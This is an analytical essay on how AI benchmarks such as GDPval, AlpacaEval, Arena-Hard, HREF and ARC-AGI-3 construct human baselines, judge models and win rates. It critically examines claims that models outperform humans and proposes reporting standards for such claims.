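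Graders judged presentation as well as correctness, which is reasonable because clients care about layout too. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest against the professionals among the seven models in the first round and stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, but it was not the most accurate model. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

GPT-5 often produced PDFs with black squares in place of characters, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. In one experiment, the researchers wrote a long prompt telling it to turn every page into an image, check the result and fix any problems. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 points. The same model can therefore get different results against the same professionals' work, depending on how carefully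 someone has set it up.

### Complete instructions and a single attempt

GDPval requests contain everything the model needs, and the graders considered 89% of them well specified. But much of a professional's work is finding out what a client wants. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find a figure in the files or what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse on them, and mainly struggled to work out the missing context. No professionals did the tasks from the shorter requests, and the reference deliverables came from people who already knew the context, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people would have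 done.

The model also gets only one attempt at each deliverable, with no feedback. This could favor either side, because models can't improve a draft after a client's comment but also never have to deal with a client who changes the brief halfway through. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or conversations with other people. Among the included tasks, the 2025 models did best on those that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

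OpenAI fairly carefully limits its claim to what the benchmark tests, writing that GPT-5.2 outperforms professionals at "well-specified knowledge work tasks". This doesn't show that the model could do the professionals' jobs.

GDPval scores may be related to how people use the models at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that use of OpenAI's most advanced models tended to grow faster in business departments, such as research, sales and administration, where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero. Even a strong correlation would only describe differences between departments,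 so it couldn't confirm that a 50% win rate means parity with people.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to selecting fields by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very unevenly spread across the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a good argument if the aim is to follow the progress of the most expensive models. For comparing models with people who work at computers, a broad range of occupations, including concierges and order clerks, seems more useful.

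### A reference that can be replaced

Patwardhan and colleagues chose a win rate partly because it has "no upper limit", in the sense that evaluators can keep making the comparison harder. The rate can't exceed 100%, and it stops being informative once models beat the professionals nearly every time, just as a test with an answer key does once the best models get nearly everything right. But evaluators can then replace the professionals' deliverables with stronger ones, including those of a good model, and keep using the same tasks.

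This does keep the benchmark useful for comparing models. A model that beats the professionals in 90% of comparisons might win only 45% against a better model, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

The drawback is that the 50% line would no longer mark parity with professionals' work. A chart that continued across the change would show the best model falling from 90% to 45%, although its work was as good as before. OpenAI could keep the human comparison by including the professional's deliverable as one of the entries, since GDPval's graders can rank more than two deliverables at once.

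## Win rates against a model's answers

OpenAI has only suggested replacing GDPval's human references with a model's work, but AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have always used a model's responses as the reference. The judge is also a model, sometimes the same one. A score of 50% on these leaderboards means parity with the reference model, so a higher score isn't evidence that a model beats people.

### AlpacaEval

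AlpacaEval tests how well models follow instructions. It has 805 instructions, each with a fixed reference response. In the first version, from 2023, the reference responses came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model released in 2022. In AlpacaEval 2.0, they come from GPT-4-Turbo, which is also the judge.

The judge sees an instruction and two unnamed outputs in random order, and is prompted to choose the one that people would consider better. Version 2.0 also counts the judge's confidence, so a model gets 0.7 of a win if the judge is 70% likely to pick its output. The win rate is the average over all the instructions.

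*RainbowPO* (2024), a paper about training methods, reports that AlpacaEval's developers validated the benchmark against 20,000 human annotations. This is evidence about how well the judge imitates people's preferences, but it doesn't provide a win rate for human-written answers.

A model can raise its win rate on AlpacaEval by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a statistical model of the judge's choices. In simplified form, the chance that the judge prefers a model's output is

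1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *l* + *i*)),

where *m* is the model's general advantage over the reference, *l* is the effect of the difference in length, and *i* reflects how the two compare on this particular instruction. After fitting these terms to the judge's verdicts, the evaluator sets *l* to zero and averages the resulting probabilities.

If *m* is −0.2, *l* is 0.6 and *i* is zero, the ordinary win rate is 60%, but without the length term it is 45%. This model was above the 50% line only because its answers were longer than the reference model's.

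The correction always gives the reference a win rate of exactly 50% against itself. Neither side has an advantage in general, in length or on any instruction, so all three terms are zero and the formula gives 1/2.

*RainbowPO* reports that length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Length control doesn't completely remove the effect of length, though. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers told one small model to write answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%.

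### Arena-Hard and the choice of reference

Arena-Hard has 500 requests selected automatically from those that users sent to Chatbot Arena. Its first reference model was GPT-4-0314, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. The judge gives one of five verdicts: much better, slightly better, tie, slightly worse or much worse.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a dataset of these verdicts, converts them to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them for each model. Two equal sources still get 50%. If the five verdicts are worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, a model that is slightly better on 60% of the requests and much worse on the other 40% scores 45%, although its ordinary win rate would be 60%. The average partly reflects how badly a model loses, which a win rate doesn't measure.

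The next table shows how some of these scores would change with a stronger reference. The first column has the published averages. The other columns have predictions from the Bradley–Terry model that treat those averages as win rates.

| Model | Against GPT-4-0314 | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 79.1% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 71.4% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
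| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 68.5% | 50.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.0% | 35.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4-0314 | 50.0% | 31.5% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large (February 2024) | 43.7% | 26.3% | 17.0% |

Every score falls when the reference model changes, even though the models being scored stay the same. Llama 3.1 70B drops from just above 50% to far below it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays above 50% against GPT-4 Turbo but not against o1-mini. None of these scores measures how a person would have done on the same requests.

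The order stays the same here because the Bradley–Terry model guarantees it. Real rankings can change with the reference, as Xu and colleagues found when they used each of 20 language models as the reference in turn.

### Biases of model judges

Replacing the judge can change scores as much as replacing the reference. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had three judges compare the same models with AlpacaEval 2.0's references. The human judges were two of the researchers, who compared responses to a sample of 80 instructions.

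| Model | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the reference) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 42.7% | 13.9% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 72B Chat | 17.1% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.7% | 9.2% | 23.8% |

All three of the other models did much worse when judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the benchmark's usual judge, than when judged by people. GPT-4-Turbo may have favoured its own answers, but it may also have been better than people at spotting mistakes. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

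Li and colleagues also estimated how much each judge's choices between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena depended on 29 properties, such as length, politeness and number of errors. They counted words to measure length, used GPT-4-Turbo to assess the other properties, and fitted a statistical model to each judge's choices. They estimated that if two answers were otherwise equal, GPT-4-Turbo would choose the one with fewer severe errors 76% of the time, and people would choose it 63% of the time. However, GPT-4-Turbo had also identified the errors, so its 76% partly reflects agreement with its own assessments.

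The researchers then tried to exploit these preferences by instructing models to write answers with the three properties that a judge favored most, or the three it favored least, for that kind of request. This shifted scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 by up to 31.94 points. The largest shift occurred when GPT-3.5-Turbo compared answers GPT-4-Turbo wrote under these extra instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary answers.

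| Judge | No extra instructions | Most-liked properties | Least-liked properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.0% | 81.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.0% | 50.8% | 22.1% |
| People (80 instructions) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% |

A model can thus appear far better than itself if the judge is weak. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the largest gain from these instructions among the four models tested was 2.76 points, so the headline figure greatly overstates how easily someone could have climbed the official leaderboard this way. Lowering a score was much easier, and GPT-4-Turbo's fell by 27.92 points.

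These judges are several generations old, but newer ones still have some of the same problems. In a test of 27 models described in an April 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko, the model with the least position bias, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, reversed its choice 19.8% of the time when the order of the answers changed. A judge choosing at random would reverse its choice about half the time.

More encouragingly, a check reported in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* found very little bias among judges towards their own model families. The company, which tests AI models, uses GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to mark legal documents against a checklist. A checklist probably leaves less room for such a bias than an open choice between two documents does.

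### HREF: a human guide and a model opponent

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) brought human writing back into this kind of comparison with *HREF*. They hired experts to write 4,258 instructions and a response to each, covering 11 kinds of task, such as brainstorming, summarising and fact checking. A model's response is compared with one by Llama 3.1 405B, and the human response is used to help decide which is better.

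The researchers chose the method for each kind of task by testing several on 438 instructions, for which people had compared pairs of model responses.

- **Seven kinds of task.** Llama 3.1 70B is the judge and sees the human response as a guide.
- **Open questions and fact checking.** There is no judge. A program measures which of the two responses is more similar to the human one.
- **Brainstorming and summarising.** Llama 3.1 70B judges without seeing the human response.

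Showing the judge models the human response usually raised their agreement with people. GPT-4's rose from 59.4% to 62.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 66.2% to 67.9%. The combination of methods reached 69.4%, above the 67.0% agreement between people. The 69.4% is probably slightly too high, because Lyu and colleagues picked the best method for each kind of task using the same data on which they measured agreement.

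The human responses serve as guides, and no model's win rate is measured against them, so they don't provide a human baseline. A model that scores 50% is level with Llama 3.1 405B, but could be far better or far worse than the experts who wrote the guides.

The design also makes it hard to score the experts themselves afterwards. On open questions and fact checking, an expert's response would win every time, because responses are judged by their similarity to that same text. On the seven kinds of task with a guided judge, the judge would have the expert's own response as the guide. A fair human score would need a second group of experts to answer the same instructions.

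Similarity to a human response can also be a poor measure of quality. GPT4All 13B Snoozy, a weak model from 2023, won 90.2% of its comparisons on open questions but only 9.9% overall. Mistral Large, one of the best models tested, won 58.8% of its comparisons on open questions. Brevity may partly explain this. On open questions in the smaller set, always choosing the shorter response matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, more often than any model judge did.

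Using the experts' responses as the opponents would have been the simplest way to get a human parity line. Lyu and colleagues tried this with four model judges, and all four strongly preferred the models' responses. The researchers suspect that the judges favor the style of model writing and overlook other qualities, such as correctness.

That is plausible, but *HREF* doesn't report what people would have chosen in the same comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the judges' preference is a bias. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, crowdworkers also often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones.

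Llama 3.1 70B has the best score on the leaderboard, 49.8%, but it is also the judge, so self-preference may have raised its score. The paper also counts a tie as half a win in one place and as a full win in another. If the method produces ties as rarely as the human annotators did (4.9%), this would change a score by only about 2.5 points, but that could move Llama 3.1 70B above 50%.

### GDPval-AA: from verdicts to ratings

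GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. It uses the 220 public tasks, but models judge the deliverables, whereas OpenAI paid professionals to do so. In the first version of GDPval-AA, Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' work and recorded a win, loss or tie, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

The current version, 2.1, works like this:

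1. Each model does the tasks in a software environment with web access and up to 250 turns per task.
2. One of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) compares two models' submissions for the same task without knowing which models made them.
3. At first, the system pairs models widely. Later it favours pairs with similar ratings, because those comparisons are the most informative.
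4. A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns all the verdicts into Elo ratings, with each tie as half a win for both sides. It allows for judges that sometimes pick the weaker submission.

The allowance in the last step comes from past GDPval-AA verdicts, so it can compensate for random mistakes but not for a preference that all three judges share.

Elo ratings have no natural zero, so Artificial Analysis has to fix one point on the scale. It has changed that point more than once. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2, with "human performance at 1000". Claude Opus 4.8 was then rated 1638, compared with 1890 on the earlier scale, and GPT-5.5 was rated 1531, compared with 1769. Both ratings dropped by about 250 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's expected win rate against GPT-5.5 fell only from 67% to 65%. This small change may come from the new judges and the higher turn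 limit.

Version 2 therefore had a point that was supposed to represent people. The announcement doesn't explain how Artificial Analysis measured it. An unsigned wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, describes that point as the level of the human experts' deliverables.

If so, the ratings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's results. GPT-5.5's lead of 531 points implies a win rate of about 95.5% against people. But when professionals judged the comparisons, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of them. Even if none of those were ties, that rate would correspond to a lead of only 300 points.

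The model judges' preference for model writing could explain part of the gap. The models also used different software in the two tests. If most comparisons were between models with similar ratings, few would have compared the top models directly with human work. Their lead over people would then depend on a long chain of comparisons between models, in which small errors can add up.

In version 2.1, the fixed point is again a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, and the 15 highest entries are all models. The methodology gives no human rating on this scale, so 1000 may no longer represent people. On AA-Briefcase, another of the company's tests of office work, 1000 is the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium effort.

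### Reliable rankings without a human level

A developer who wants to know which of two models is better may not care what 50% or 1000 represents. If a judge's biases affect all models about equally, they can distort the scores without changing how the models rank.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, ranked models on questions with known answers, both by pairwise comparisons and by accuracy, and found that the two rankings agreed strongly. This is good evidence against the worry that judges mostly reward style. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as creative writing, where accuracy can't be measured.

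The older results partly support this defence. In Li and colleagues' comparison of judges, Llama 2's score ranged from 13.9% to 42.7%, but all three judges ranked the four models in the same order. When Lyu and colleagues replaced their judge's prompt with AlpacaEval's, the new scores of 33 models correlated at 0.95 with the originals.

But the ranking depends on the test. When Li and colleagues ran the three lower-placed models on MT-Bench, where the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, the order reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo came first and Llama 2 last, with GPT-4-Turbo again as the judge.

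Adding people to a ranking creates another problem, because a bias towards model writing helps every competitor except them. Suppose careful human judges would give model A a 45% win rate against people and model B 55%, so people should rank between them. A judge whose bias is worth 100 Elo points to every model would instead give them win rates of 59% and 68%. It would still correctly rank B above A but would put people last.

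## When a score supports the claim "better than humans"

Readers usually see a benchmark result as a chart where a model's line crosses the human line, or as an announcement that a model has reached "human parity", and few see how the human baseline was made.

### Eleven benchmarks on one scale

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, has a chart of this kind. It covers eleven benchmarks, from recognising objects in photographs to fixing software bugs. For each benchmark and year, it shows

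100% × (best model's score / human score).

A model that scores 84% where people score 80% is at 105%, which Stanford HAI describes as performing 5% better than the human baseline.

The chart shows human performance as the same line at 100% for every benchmark, but the published human scores were calculated in very different ways. The SQuAD 2.0 score comes from a majority vote of crowdworkers. The SuperGLUE score is an average over tasks, most of them scored by majority vote. MMLU's expert score is an estimate based on top exam candidates.

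Stanford HAI took the models' scores from leaderboards, papers and company announcements, and assumes they are accurate, according to the appendix to its report. The appendix gives no sources for the human scores, which is a problem when a benchmark has several, as GPQA Diamond does. Stanford HAI lists GPQA Diamond among the benchmarks where models have reached or approached the human level since its previous annual report. But o1 had already outscored OpenAI's own panel of experts on it in 2024, so the chart probably uses a higher human score.

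The choice of human baseline can greatly change the result. On MMLU, a score of 90% is about the same as the estimated expert score (89.8%) but 2.6 times the crowdworkers' score (34.5%). Random guessing would score 25%, which is 72% of the crowdworkers' score.

The ratio also makes large differences look small when people do well. If people score 98% and a model scores 99%, the model is at 101% of human level, but it makes half as many mistakes.

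Scaled scores are also easy to mistake for raw ones. Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, rose from about 60% to close to 100% in 2025. These figures are presumably percentages of the human level, since the same chapter reports a raw score of about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025.

### Why the two baselines do not average

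All eleven benchmarks have answers that can be checked, and Stanford HAI shows Chatbot Arena's ratings in separate charts. Adding a pairwise comparison with people to the main chart would cause a new problem. A hypothetical model with one result of each kind illustrates it.

| | Test with an answer key | Pairwise comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 84% correct | 75% win rate |
| Human baseline | 80% correct | 50% win rate |
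| Model as a percentage of the baseline | 105% | 150% |
| Highest possible percentage | 125% | 200% |

The average of 105% and 150% is 127.5%, but this number has no useful meaning because the two scores have different maximums. The maximum on the first task is only 125%, because people already get 80% of the questions right. On the second, the baseline is always 50%, so the maximum is always 200%. The scores therefore don't show that the model is ten times as far ahead of people on the second task as on the first.

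Generation tasks therefore dominate the average. Suppose model A gets every question right (125%) and wins half of its comparisons (100%), for an average of 112.5%. Model B gets 72% of the questions right (90%) and wins 75% of its comparisons (150%), for an average of 120%. Model B has the higher average, although it does worse than people on the questions and model A does at least as well as people on both tasks.

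Using wins-or-ties rates would make this worse. GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval would become 170% of human level, with every tie counted as a win.

Tests with an answer key can distort an average in the same way if people find some of them very hard. Human experts scored 53.7% on LongBench v2, which tests understanding of very long documents, so a perfect model would get 186% of the human score. On a test where people score 95%, it would get only 105%.

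### Counts, separate averages and percentiles

A simple alternative is to count the tasks on which the model is ahead, which gives each task the same weight, whatever its scale. On this measure, people would still have led on SuperGLUE in January 2021, when DeBERTa passed the human average but was ahead on only three of the eight tasks. PaLM would still have led on BIG-bench, since it beat the average person on 65% of the tasks.

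A count ignores the size of each lead, however, so a lead of 0.1 points has the same weight as one of 30. A third category for differences within the margin of error would help with this. The count also depends on how the benchmark's creators divided the material into tasks.

The evaluator can also report the two kinds of result separately. The invented model scores 4 points higher than people on the test with an answer key and wins 75% of its comparisons with them. Both statements are easy to understand, but they don't give a single ranking of models.

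Percentiles give a common scale. A win rate is already the model's average percentile among writers if the reference responses are a fair sample of their work. For a test with an answer key, the evaluator can rank the model's total score among individual people's scores. If 84% is higher than the scores of 70 out of 100 test-takers, the model is at the 70th percentile. Averaging 70 and 75 is much more reasonable than averaging 105 and 150, because 50 marks the middle of the human group on both tasks.

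Calculating a model's percentile among humans requires separate scores for many people, which most benchmarks don't have. A majority vote gives only one score, which isn't enough. The representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues propose would supply these scores, at least for tasks that don't need an expert.

It might seem easier to compare the model with one person question by question, as in the earlier film-review example. If each tie is half a win, the model's win rate is

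50% + (model's accuracy − person's accuracy) / 2,

because the model's wins minus its losses equal the difference in accuracy. With 84% against 80%, the win rate is 52%. Both tasks now have a 50% line, but a perfect model would still get only 60% on this one, since it ties on every question that the person also gets right. Generation tasks would continue to dominate.

### The human baseline in ARC-AGI-3

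ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs the earlier ARC puzzle benchmarks. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The games contain no language, but one of the most prominent recent claims about human parity is based on them.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt per game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes. The foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished.

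The human baseline for each level of a game is a number of actions. The foundation ranks the people who finished the level by how few actions they used and takes the upper median. If five of the ten people who tried the level finished it, the baseline is the third-lowest action count. If only two finished, it is the higher of their two counts.

A model's score for a level is

(baseline actions / model's actions)²,

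with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A model that finishes every level in exactly the baseline number of actions gets 100%.

Most people would score well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

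The scoring rule limits how high each of these players can score. Someone who finishes six of a game's eight levels can get at most (1 + 2 + … + 6) / (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 58%. Applying this limit to all the published results gives an average human score of no more than about 64%, even if every player had matched the baseline on each level they finished. The true average must be lower because many of the finishers used more actions than the baseline.

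ARC Prize originally used a stricter baseline, the second-best player on each level, but found that one lucky early choice could decide that player's result. Switching to the median and raising the cap on each level increased scores by about half a point.

### GPT-6 Astra's results

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that, by this measure, the model "matched and surpassed human parity".

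ARC Prize also writes that the model beat "the median tested human" on those levels. This understates the result, because when fewer than half of the players finish a level, the median tested human doesn't finish it, and the baseline reflects a better player's performance.

The result does depend on the setup, as the scores on 55 private games show.

| Setup | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
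|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| OpenAI's adapter | maximum | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| OpenAI's adapter | high | 99.9% | $18,817 |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compresses the history when it gets too long. The 96% comes from the adapter run that scored 98.6%, although OpenAI cites it in the same announcement as the 99.9%.

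In ARC Prize's tests, the gap between the two setups was even wider at every lower reasoning effort. At medium effort, for example, the model scored 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% with the adapter.

GPT-6 Astra probably beat the average player even in the standard setup, where it scored 62.7%, since the tested players averaged at most 64% on easier games. It didn't match the baseline there, which would have supported a stronger claim. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%.

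### Which setup is the fair one

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes an earlier dispute over the same settings. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

Both arguments are reasonable. A shared setup is best for comparing models with each other, but for comparing a model with people, the adapter seems closer to the human test because people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

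Comparing scores across the two setups is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, with a footnote about two changed settings for Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web had published the misleading comparison in its own launch coverage.

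Even how the game is shown to a model can affect its score. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official setup, which describes each screen as a grid of numbers, and 47.3% when given pictures instead. More time, a continuous conversation, notes and tools for looking back at earlier screens raised the score to 99.0%.

ARC Prize states that people and models received identical information. This may be true in a narrow sense, since the numbers given to models encode the same colours people saw, but people would surely find the games much harder as grids of 4,096 numbers.

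### What a claim needs to state

A claim that a model is better than humans should specify the following:

- which people the baseline represents, and how their results became one score
- whether people and the model had the same items, information, time and tools
- how uncertain both scores are
- how ties count, if the score comes from comparisons.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out similar requirements in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has three items about human baselines, each with a minimum requirement and further details needed for full credit.

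| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | how many there were, and their qualifications | how the evaluators recruited them |
| Their results | a suitable summary, such as the mean | uncertainty, the reason for choosing this summary, and differences from the model's test |
| The conditions | time allowed and resources | incentives and the time people actually spent |

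STREAM covers the first of the four points well. Otherwise, readers may not realize that a figure for "humans" comes from a tiny or unusual group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tested the private puzzles of the first ARC benchmark and scored 97% and 98%. The crowdworkers in *H-ARC* averaged 64.2% on a different, public set of ARC puzzles, even with three attempts at each. Few readers would guess that the higher scores came from only two people.

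STREAM is more lenient on the second point. It asks evaluators only to disclose differences between the two tests, and a report can meet the minimum without disclosing or removing them. That makes sense for a reporting standard, but disclosure alone doesn't make a comparison fair. On LongBench v2, the best model in the Stanford HAI report scored 57.7%, four points above the experts, who had only 15 minutes per question. The time limit is public, but we still don't know whether the model would beat experts who had an hour per question.

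STREAM also requires a margin of error for the model's score as part of its minimum standard, but requires one for the human score only as part of full credit. Human samples are usually much smaller, so the uncertainty in human scores tends to matter more.

Two invented results from McCaslin and colleagues show how to use both margins. Fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and a model averages 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The intervals overlap slightly, which might suggest that there is no clear difference. But the margin of error on a difference between independent scores is

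√(10.3² + 5.2²) = 11.5 points,

and the experts lead by 14.7. Their lead is therefore statistically significant. Comparing the model's interval with the experts' average alone would have made it look more certain than it is.

The human-baseline items in STREAM don't cover ties, presumably because its benchmarks score answers instead of comparing them. For a pairwise result, the evaluator should report wins, ties and losses separately. GPT-6 Astra's 96% is unusually clear about ties because it includes only levels where the model used fewer actions than the baseline, so a level with equal numbers counts against the model.

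The ARC-AGI-3 claim is weaker on uncertainty. ARC Prize gives no margin of error for the 96%, and some of the baselines come from only a handful of players who finished. The model used about half as many actions on average, so testing more players probably wouldn't reverse the overall result, but it could change the result on individual levels.

A careless human test can produce a low human score, which makes the model look more impressive in a product announcement. In a weapons test, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, a low human score can make the model look more dangerous than it is.

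### The argument from cost

The main objection to these requirements is that good human baselines are expensive, especially when only experts can do the task. In an example of good practice from McCaslin and colleagues, experts earn $200 an hour and have up to eight hours for the test. Fifteen of them would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. At the same rate, having a second professional do each of GDPval's 220 public tasks would cost about $300,000.

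Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that such costs will keep rising. As models improve, only the hardest questions still separate them, and few people can write those. Private companies also pay for less of this work than would be best for society, because others share the benefit of a good benchmark. The argument is about writing questions, but it also applies to answering them, since the same few experts would have to take the test.

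Their mathematical model assumes that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty, so it isn't evidence that this happens. The evidence on pay comes from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour. The general point is still plausible for specialist work.

The cost argument is much less convincing for tasks that ordinary people can do. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human tests at about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. At that rate, testing ten people on each of 55 games would cost about $7,000, less than half the price of GPT-6 Astra's cheapest run in the table above. All 2,893 attempts in the study, including those on games that the foundation later rejected, would cost about $37,000. These figures leave out recruitment and the testing centre, but paying the participants was clearly affordable.

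STREAM allows evaluators to omit a human baseline if it would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, but they must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. For example, experts could agree in advance on what score would be worrying, or the evaluator could compare the model with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that repeated comparisons with ever stronger models can hide how capable all of them have become.

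Evaluators can report what they already know about the human score at no extra cost. If the score is the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 questions, they can say so and claim that the model beat that group's majority vote. This claim is narrower than "better than humans" but may well be true.
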